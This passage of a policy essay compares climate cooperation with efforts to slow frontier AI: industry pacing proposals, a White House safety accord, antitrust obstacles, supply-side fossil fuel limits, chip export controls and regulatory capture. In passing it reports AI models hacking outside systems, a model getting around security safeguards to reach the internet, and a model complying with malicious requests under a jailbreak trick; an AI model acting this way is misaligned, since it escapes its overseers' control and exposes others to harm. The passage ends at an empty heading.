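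Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, but he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study the dangerous behaviour of real systems. He had not seen the point of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to show such behaviour.

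Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some banks in a similar way, but the AI version is somewhat weaker because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank.

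Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" the same day and said his company would do it too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Four days later, however, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to the evaluators.

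Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and some other technology executives disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them.

Investors also had a large stake in rapid progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

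### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

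- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Under its fourth layer, the auditors report to the company's own board. The board can order changes if the auditors find problems, but it also answers to shareholders, who may lose money if a model's release is delayed.

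None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu judged the accord to have made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures.

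On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers might have helped, because they require someone to follow up on such warnings and tell the board. But the outcome would still have depended on the directors, and the accord gives outsiders no power to overrule them.

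### Anthropic's delay

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to delay training, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time for safety and security. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research how to make later models more capable.

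Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. They proposed that the industry adopt shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, whereas Anthropic had changed its own schedule.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how long this would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes the delay lasts six weeks and estimates a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can begin the postponed training with better methods. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

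The 14-day wait does more if a company keeps it up, because it applies again to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each model's use in research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from very wide ranges of possible outcomes and are calculated on the assumption that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed making the longer wait a legal requirement, but this would still fall well short of what the AI Futures Project wants. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group favours pausing AI research and development as soon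 as possible and then negotiating.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So even the two sides that want slower progress disagree about how much slowing is enough. The estimate of 2 to 3 days matters more to a group that wants years than to a company that has described its measures as first steps. It is still a useful check on anyone who assumes that delaying training by six weeks also delays the danger by six weeks.

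### Why rivals may not simply agree

Antitrust law, which bars competitors from making deals that harm customers, applies to agreements between AI companies but not to agreements between governments to limit emissions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat the most harmful kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

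A promise to slow down is legally risky because it limits what customers can buy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a scheme in which one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its rivals then pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. A court could treat a signed contract to pause as a restriction on output, but if each developer decides to pause by itself, there is probably no agreement for a court to condemn.

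| What companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model without consulting rivals | Low |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for safety rules | Low |
| Companies share unreleased models or secret safety research | Uncertain |
| Companies agree to pause or to limit the pace of progress | High |

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on price competition among its members. The association argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts. AI developers could argue that their case is different because customers also benefit from safe products, but they could not count on a court to weigh the risk of catastrophe against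 the loss of competition.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Part of their evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded to Amodei on the day he published. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

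Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. He was right about the first of Amodei's steps, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without agreeing anything with a rival. The second step is different because a common limit on the rate of progress is an agreement between competitors. A US waiver would also not settle the question in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver there.

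An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many of the experts would, however, welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can review a proposed agreement and say in advance whether they would challenge it.

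Such guidance could help even with cooperation that is probably legal. An article in Just Security reports that companies' lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies about security, because the law is unclear. Antitrust law therefore discourages both pauses that might greatly harm competition and some sharing of safety information that would do it little harm.

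Corporate climate alliances have faced the same obstacle. Insurers left an alliance similar to the banks' in 2023, after Republican attorneys general suggested that it might violate antitrust law. Emissions agreements therefore lose their advantage over AI agreements when the parties are companies.

### What fast agreement is worth

Four company leaders backed slower development within a single day, and six companies signed an accord 17 days later. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. A small group can clearly agree quickly, as Olson's theory would suggest, but the companies were fast partly because each had to give up so little. A developer that wanted to race could sign the accord as easily as one that wanted everyone to slow down, so a signature is weak evidence of which game the companies think they are playing.

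Anthropic's delay is better evidence because the company gave something up, even if only a little. OpenAI also gave something up when it delayed in September, but it did so after a security failure, and a company may stop after an accident without being willing to slow down beforehand.

The lack of enforcement would matter less if developers were in a stag hunt, because each would keep its promise as long as it could see the others keeping theirs. The evaluators may therefore be the most valuable part of the 2026 promises. Cheating is much more tempting when detection is slow, and evaluators working inside a company could detect it considerably faster. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them.

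An auditor who reports only to a company's board gives competitors no new reason to trust the company. An evaluator could instead confirm publicly whether the company had kept to a stated limit, without revealing how its models work. This would also be safer under antitrust law than having rivals exchange their plans directly.

Evaluators can't help if a company decides that keeping its promise is no longer worthwhile. The banks' alliance lost its six largest American members in about a month, once membership brought more political trouble than goodwill. The other banks could carry on for a while because there were more than a hundred of them. A pacing agreement among five leading developers would have too few members to do the same if one left.

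## Can the supply of fossil fuels or AI chips be restricted at the source?

Supply-side restrictions limit the production or sale of an input instead of its use. Their appeal is that even a company that breaks its promise to use less fuel or compute can't burn coal that nobody mines or train a model on chips that nobody will sell it.

Limits on fossil fuel supply also give a regulator fewer parties to watch. Under a carbon tax or emissions trading scheme, the regulator has to measure emissions from hundreds or thousands of power stations and factories. Their owners know more about those emissions than the regulator does, and governments usually exempt the smaller sites. Coal mines and oilfields are fewer and larger, and their owners already measure their output for tax purposes. A limit at the mine raises the price of the fuel for every user. Foreign governments can also check fairly easily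 whether a mine has closed, which helps countries that don't trust one another's emissions accounts.

Voters may prefer supply-side restrictions too. Taxes on extracting fuel are fairly popular in North America, even in places that generally dislike taxes, perhaps because people expect the companies to pay them. A ban on new coal mines would keep out competitors, so owners of existing mines might even welcome it, much as DuPont came to welcome limits on CFCs.

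### What happens when one producer stops

The usual objection is that other producers will fill the gap. How much they fill depends on how strongly producers and users respond to the price. Let s, the elasticity of supply, be the percentage by which producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%, and let d, the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which users cut back.

Suppose a small oil producer with 1% of the world market shuts down. The price rises by p per cent, until the other producers' extra output and the users' savings together make up for the missing oil:

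sp + dp = 1

The price therefore rises by 1/(s + d) per cent, and world use falls by d/(s + d) per cent. Other producers replace the remaining s/(s + d) of the cut, which is the leakage. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.4, the price rises by 1%, other producers pump an extra 0.6% and users cut back by 0.4%. Each barrel withdrawn reduces world use by only 0.4 barrels, so leakage is 60%.

Cuts in demand leak as well. If a country burns one barrel less, the price falls, other countries burn more, and world use drops by only s/(s + d), or 0.6 barrels. In this simple model, the leakage rates for supply cuts and demand cuts always add up to 100%.

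Combining the two policies removes the leakage. If a group of countries produces one barrel less and also burns one barrel less, world use falls by one barrel (0.4 + 0.6). The price doesn't change, so nobody outside the group has a reason to produce or burn more. *Partners, Not Rivals*, a report from the research institute Resources for the Future, calls supply-side policies underappreciated because they complement limits on demand in this way. Governments already target both supply and demand in other markets. Australia, for example, licenses tobacco producers and sellers, taxes smokers heavily and pays for campaigns to persuade them to stop.

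### How much leaks in practice

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) averages nine published estimates of s for crude oil and 21 of d, getting 0.42 and 0.33, which puts leakage at 56%. The individual estimates vary enough that leakage could range from 32% (lowest s, highest d) to 82% (highest s, lowest d).

The emissions saved also depend on which oil stays in the ground. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions from extraction to final use, compared with 520 for an average barrel. If average oil replaces 57% of each barrel withdrawn, withdrawing a barrel from the oil sands saves about 350 kilograms and withdrawing an average one saves about 220. Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different assumptions, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them.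 The claim that other producers will always replace all the withdrawn oil is therefore wrong. It could be true only if users ignored the price or if other producers could supply unlimited oil without the price rising.

*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studies 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Because many oil companies work in several countries, the researchers could compare how the same company behaved where the tax changed and where it didn't. Raising the tax by one percentage point reduced exploration spending by 2.6%. It had no measurable effect on output from existing conventional wells, although shale producers cut back. The researchers then simulated a 20-point tax increase, first worldwide and then only in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

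| Policy | Period | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| One barrel withdrawn (Prest and colleagues) | Long run | 56% |
| Higher oil tax in OECD countries only (Ahlvik and colleagues) | First five years | 16–37% |
| The same tax | By 2100 | 58–82% |
| The same tax | Cumulative, 2020–2100 | 47–73% |

Leakage grows over time because new oilfields take years to find and develop. The 2026 war with Iran tested the short-run response. Kilian and Patel found in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* that American oil production effectively did not respond to the price within a quarter. If this response, s, is zero everywhere, nothing leaks. A restriction on oil therefore works best at first and may later lose more than half of its effect, unless users have found alternatives by then. Ahlvik and colleagues left out consumers' growing ability to switch, so their long-run leakage figures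 may be too high.

*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) reports that most published estimates of leakage from demand-side climate policies are between 5% and 25%. It also cites one estimate of 130%, which would mean that the policy raised world emissions. These estimates cover more than oil and include the effect of factories moving abroad, so they can't be compared directly with the simple oil calculation.

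The OECD scenario also shows why such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Consumers and oil companies in its member countries would lose, while oil companies elsewhere would gain from the higher price. Governments everywhere would collect more revenue, which might be the best argument for joining.

### Selling early, and paying others not to sell

In *Public policies against global warming*, Sinn (2008) argued that climate policy had focused on the users of fossil fuels and neglected the owners. He began with an extreme case in which owners extract the same amount whatever the price. Other countries then buy every barrel that one country saves, at a lower price, so total emissions don't change. In the formula above, this is the case where s = 0 and leakage from a demand cut is 100%.

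In a worse case, owners extract their fuel sooner. Suppose an owner could sell a barrel of oil today for $60 after spending $20 to extract it. Investing the $40 profit at 5% would give $42 in a year, so if extraction still costs $20, waiting pays only if next year's price is above $62. An owner who expects $66 will wait. If governments then announce a carbon tax that will reduce next year's price to $58, the owner will sell today instead, increasing emissions this year. Sinn named this the "green paradox", and *The Green Paradox* (2015) warned that policies to reduce future demand could speed up global warming.

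The logic is sound, but Prest and colleagues point out that there is little empirical support for models in which oil owners time their extraction this way. Ahlvik and colleagues' finding on existing wells also counts against a rapid response, because the owner of a well already pumping at its limit can't do much to speed up extraction. Owners could still drill new wells sooner. A direct limit on extraction would prevent that once it was in force, but a ban announced ten years ahead could cause the same rush as a tax announced that far ahead.

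The case for acting is stronger before a mine opens than after. Suppose coal costs $50 a tonne to dig, and the owner needs another $30 a tonne to recover the cost of building the mine. Nobody would build it if they expected a price below $80. Once it exists, it will keep running at any price above $50, because the construction money has already been spent. If the owner goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy the mine cheaply and carry on. A carbon tax that lowers the price miners receive to $60 would prevent a new mine but not close an existing one.

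Harstad proposed that countries worried about the climate should buy foreign fuel deposits and leave them unused. The best ones to buy are the most expensive to exploit. Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel, and a group of countries wants to make a cut in its own production that would raise the price to $66. Foreign deposits that cost between $60 and $66 a barrel to exploit would then become profitable, and their output would be the leakage. These deposits are worth nothing at today's price and at most $6 a barrel after the rise, so their owners should sell them cheaply. Once the group owns them, the price can rise to $66 without bringing any new foreign oil to market. In the formula, the purchase makes s zero over that price range.

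Conservation groups have made similar bargains. In 1987 two of them bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000 and exchanged it for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

Harstad treats the buyers as a single party, but real countries would be tempted to free-ride on one another's purchases. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní national park untouched if foreign donors paid it $3.6 billion. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the president gave up the plan. A future government could also take back a deposit that its predecessor had sold, and the buyers could not easily stop it.

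### Have producers agreed to produce less?

Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in November 2021. Its core members promise to stop issuing licences for new oil and gas exploration and to phase out extraction in line with climate goals. Ahlvik and colleagues list no major producer among the countries that joined. Canada, Norway, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the United Arab Emirates belong instead to the Net-Zero Producers Forum, which aims to reduce the emissions from producing fuel but makes no promise to produce less of it. New Zealand banned new offshore exploration in 2018 but repealed the ban in 2025.

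A larger group met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 for the first Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels. Fifty-seven countries attended, and 27 of them sent ministers, deputy ministers or ambassadors, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that records international negotiations. The hosts, Colombia and the Netherlands, said in the conference summary (Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels, 2026) that a large group of countries representing about a third of the world economy was ready to move faster.

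The conference produced no binding limit on production. The Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026) describes the outcomes, which include a second conference in 2027, as a platform for countries to work together. More than 25 countries are developing a binding fossil fuel treaty, according to *COP31*, a page by the campaign group Fossil Fuel Treaty. The campaign hopes countries will agree to start formal negotiations at the second conference, which Tuvalu and Ireland will lead in July.

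PBS News reports in *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) that Colombia had left the coalition by November. The remaining members went to that month's United Nations climate talks in Turkey planning to present new national strategies. The campaign titled its statement on the talks *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*.

Forner, Grant and Hare (2026), in *Santa Marta opens a new front for fossil fuel phase out*, consider the absence of some major producers an advantage, because those countries have blocked progress at the UN talks. Their absence probably does help the discussion, but it would seriously weaken any agreement to produce less, since they would increase their own output to replace what members cut. Members that import most of their fuel could still make a supply limit more effective by cutting their own demand at the same time.

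The 2025 *Production Gap Report*, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two other research organisations, found that governments together planned to produce 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77% more than would be consistent with 2°C. To be consistent with the 1.5°C limit, they would have to cut their planned 2030 production by about 55%.

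### How governments control AI chips

The controls on AI chips are far stricter, though they have a different purpose. The United States and its allies limit which AI chips China can buy and what equipment it can use to make its own, but they don't try to limit how many the world makes.

| Stage | What the controls restrict | Governments involved |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Sales to China of the most capable designs by Nvidia, AMD and others | United States |
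| Fabrication | Production of advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, chiefly by TSMC | United States and Taiwan |
| Chipmaking equipment | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the better machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet kind | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sales to China, including by South Korean makers | United States |

American rules reach so far because they apply to foreign products made with American technology, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, says that they dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute and that both have resisted some of the details.

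The American rules have changed often.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, which caught chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and restrictions on many more Chinese companies |
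| January 2025 | A plan to license AI chips worldwide, which the Trump administration withdrew in May |
| April 2025 | A block on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, which the administration lifted in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 |

The January 2026 rule was a large concession, since the H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20. The rule required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, and it capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. Trump had also announced that the US government would take a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

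China may not want all the AI chips that the United States is willing to sell it. After the United States let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The Chinese government wants its own chipmakers to have customers, so it has a reason to turn down some American chips.

### What have the chip controls achieved?

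The best evidence that the controls have worked is the small output of China's own chipmakers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. The paper also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers call the shortage of compute one of their main problems. Anthropic competes with those developers and would gain from tighter controls, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of evidence. But the executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate how far behind they are.

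A company's output can rise while its share falls. If Nvidia tripled its production between 2026 and 2027, Huawei's production would have grown by half even as its share halved. That is good enough for someone who wants to keep the American lead, but less reassuring for someone worried about what a Chinese system could do by itself.

Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months on average, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. The Cairo Review essay says DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 prove that the export controls failed to stop China from building advanced AI. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies have kept up partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls and by training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation.

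Some chips have reached China through resellers in other countries, and Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad. Stopping both forms of leakage would not stop a third, distillation, which requires no smuggling.

More efficient training weakens the controls without making them useless. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that if DeepSeek can match a leading model with a small number of chips, it could presumably build a much better one with a large number. Whoever has the most hardware also benefits from efficient methods after learning them. Anthropic adds that discovering such methods takes many experiments, which also use compute.

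Chips also determine how widely a developer can use a trained model. If two developers have equally good AI agents but one has ten times as many chips to run them on, that developer can serve ten times as many customers or put ten times as many agents to work on research. So the controls may have done more to limit the amount of AI work China can do than the quality of its best model. Comparisons of models' test scores would miss most of that effect.

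The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of the disruption to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would otherwise have funded research. China also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which Western carmakers and other manufacturers depend on.

### Less for everyone, or less for a rival

Whether a restriction has leaked depends on its purpose. Suppose the world's factories make 100 AI chips, of which 20 would go to China, and the United States bans the sale. American companies want more chips than they can get, so they buy the 20, and Chinese factories respond by making 3 more. The ban has mostly worked if it was meant to limit China's supply, which is down by 17 chips, but it has failed if it was meant to limit the world's supply, which is up by 3.

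| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chips going to China | 20 | 3 |
| Chips going to everyone else | 80 | 100 |
| World total | 100 | 103 |

The ban is 85% effective at reducing China's supply, but as a way to slow AI development worldwide it has 115% leakage, because the world ends up with more chips than before. A climate policy with this result would be a failure. The existing chip controls are therefore weak evidence that governments could restrain AI as a whole by the same means, though they show that governments can control who receives the chips.

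Oil leakage rises over time as companies open new fields. Chip leakage may rise too, because the controls give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a protected market and a strong reason to replace foreign equipment. Anthropic sees little sign of this so far and notes that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls began. Four years is a short time to build a supply chain that took other countries decades, so long-run chip leakage is still unknown.

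Substitutes help limits on fossil fuel supply but weaken limits on chip supply. When fuel becomes more expensive and a driver buys an electric car, the climate policy has succeeded. The more such alternatives there are, the less other producers offset a supply limit by selling more fuel. When chips become scarce and a developer finds a way to train the same model with fewer of them, the danger remains.

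Fuel also disappears when someone burns it, while an AI chip keeps working for years. An oil embargo starts to hurt as soon as stocks run down. If every country stopped buying AI chips tomorrow, the owners of existing data centres would keep running them as long as the income covered electricity and other running costs. A shared limit on AI would therefore have to cover the use of existing chips as well as the sale of new ones. In a contest between two countries, durability matters less as long as the total stock of chips is growing fast, because a country that can't add to its stock soon falls behind. But durability makes concessions hard to reverse. If Washington allowed H200 sales for one year and then banned them again, China would keep the computing power it had bought.

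No oil producer can cut off the world's supply alone, but several governments nearly can for advanced chips. A complete block at any one stage of production would be enough, so the countries that control lithography don't need help from those that make memory. Within a stage, though, every major supplier has to take part. If South Korea let its companies sell high-bandwidth memory to China freely, an American ban on sales by Micron, the US maker, would achieve little. Governments therefore face the same weakest-link problem as developers. Nearly all of these governments are American allies, and China's main leverage against them is its hold on critical minerals.

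### Do the controls make an agreement more or less likely?

Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to impose rules. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best if the United States is well ahead.

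The Cairo Review essay takes the opposite view, arguing that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without China, and that China is unlikely to cooperate with countries that are trying to hold back its industry. The essay also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought chips made there were bringing American companies close to a decisive advantage.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China build a joint frontier AI laboratory, with shared control and profits, in place of limits on chips. They compare the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They conclude that the two countries have more reason to cooperate the closer they are in AI development.

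A small calculation shows how controls could affect the chance of such a truce. Suppose that, relative to a truce, winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth −5. If the country's chance of winning is q, the expected value of racing is q − 5(1 − q), or 6q − 5.

| Chance that the US wins | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
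| 60% | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| 90% | +0.4 | −4.4 |

If the American chance of winning were 50% or 60%, both countries would prefer a truce. If chip controls raised it to 90%, the United States would rather race than accept an equal truce, which supports Goldstein and Salib. But China would then be desperate to avoid the race, and it could offer concessions worth more than 0.4 to the United States, such as inspections of its data centres. Both would gain from that deal, and this is roughly what Anthropic means when it says that a lead would bring better terms. The deal depends on China believing that the United States would stop racing once it had the concessions, even though it would be giving up a race it expected to win.

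A lead in AI could also encourage caution without any deal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that was well ahead did better to pause while the one behind raced. Chip controls that widen the gap might therefore make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless. The leader's incentives look very different from those under Goldstein and Salib's truce because a pause only postpones the contest, whereas the truce removes the prize.

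The leading American developers are also racing one another, so a lead over China would not by itself give them more time for safety work. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would still have to worry about losing customers to Anthropic and Google next month. Something else, such as a law or an agreement among the companies, would have to keep them from using up the lead.

The chip controls probably make an agreement between equals less likely and an agreement on American terms somewhat more likely, as long as the United States keeps its lead. The United States could also offer to relax them in return for limits that it could verify. Amodei has supported both chip controls and an eventual agreement with China, so he, at least, considers the two compatible. To limit AI as a whole, the same system of controls would have to restrict American buyers as well as Chinese ones. China would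 also have to trust a supply chain that its rival's allies control, and it will have less reason to accept this if its own chip factories catch up.

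## Does a concentrated industry capture its regulators?

Companies try to influence the export controls, carbon taxes and AI safety laws they have to obey. If AI developers can agree on restraint more easily because there are so few of them, they can presumably also agree more easily on what to ask Congress for. The danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

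### Why companies out-organise the public

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $1 billion and would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a lobbying campaign could reduce the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign would have an expected value of $100 million to each company, so any one of them might pay for all of it. Each member of the public would lose an expected $5, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting the campaign to save that amount.

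Olson's argument about group size, applied to politics, implies that concentrated industries should lobby more effectively than scattered ones. If 5,000 small firms each stood to lose $1 million from the same rule, a lobbying campaign against it would be worth only $100,000 to each, and most would leave it to the others.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries often want to be regulated because the state can give them things they can't get in the market, such as protection from new competitors. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where the railways carried freight over short distances and so were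 most exposed to competition from trucks.

Companies may therefore try to block or weaken a rule, or they may welcome one that burdens their rivals more. If safety testing costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might gain more from the smaller one's difficulties than it spends on the tests.

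A rule of this kind can still be a good one. The economist Bruce Yandle compared such cases to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. The bootleggers' support is a reason to check who gains from the details of a rule, but it doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong.

### Fossil fuel companies and climate law

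*The Climate Lobby* (Brulle 2018) uses federal disclosure reports to estimate that companies and other groups spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and transport companies together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Spending rose when a major climate bill had a realistic chance of passing.

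The disclosure reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so the spending they show for utilities includes some in support of climate bills. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) addressed this problem by using share prices to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never got a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying had lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The effect is substantial, but other causes account for most of the bill's failure.

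Companies can also influence policy by misleading the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, and on average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade.

An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12% of its opinion-style newspaper advertisements. Some 81% of those advertisements expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled the public. The study can't show how much the advertisements changed policy.

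The political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020), based on case studies of Norway, Australia and the United States, that carbon-intensive industries have a further advantage, which he calls "double representation". Their owners influence parties of the right through business groups, and their workers influence parties of the left through trade unions. The industries therefore keep their influence when the government changes. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against the terms of the planned Kyoto climate treaty, and one of the resolution's two main sponsors was a Democrat from the coal-mining state of West Virginia.

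AI developers have nothing like this support among workers. They employ few people, and many other workers fear that AI will take their jobs.

Fossil fuel companies and their customers sometimes disagreed about climate policy. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, the main industry group opposing emissions limits, in the late 1990s, while Exxon stayed. In 2009 several large utilities, including Exelon, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate legislation. Exelon, which owned many nuclear power stations, could expect to profit from a price on carbon. But these divisions were not enough to get the Waxman-Markey bill through the Senate.

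### What AI companies spend on politics

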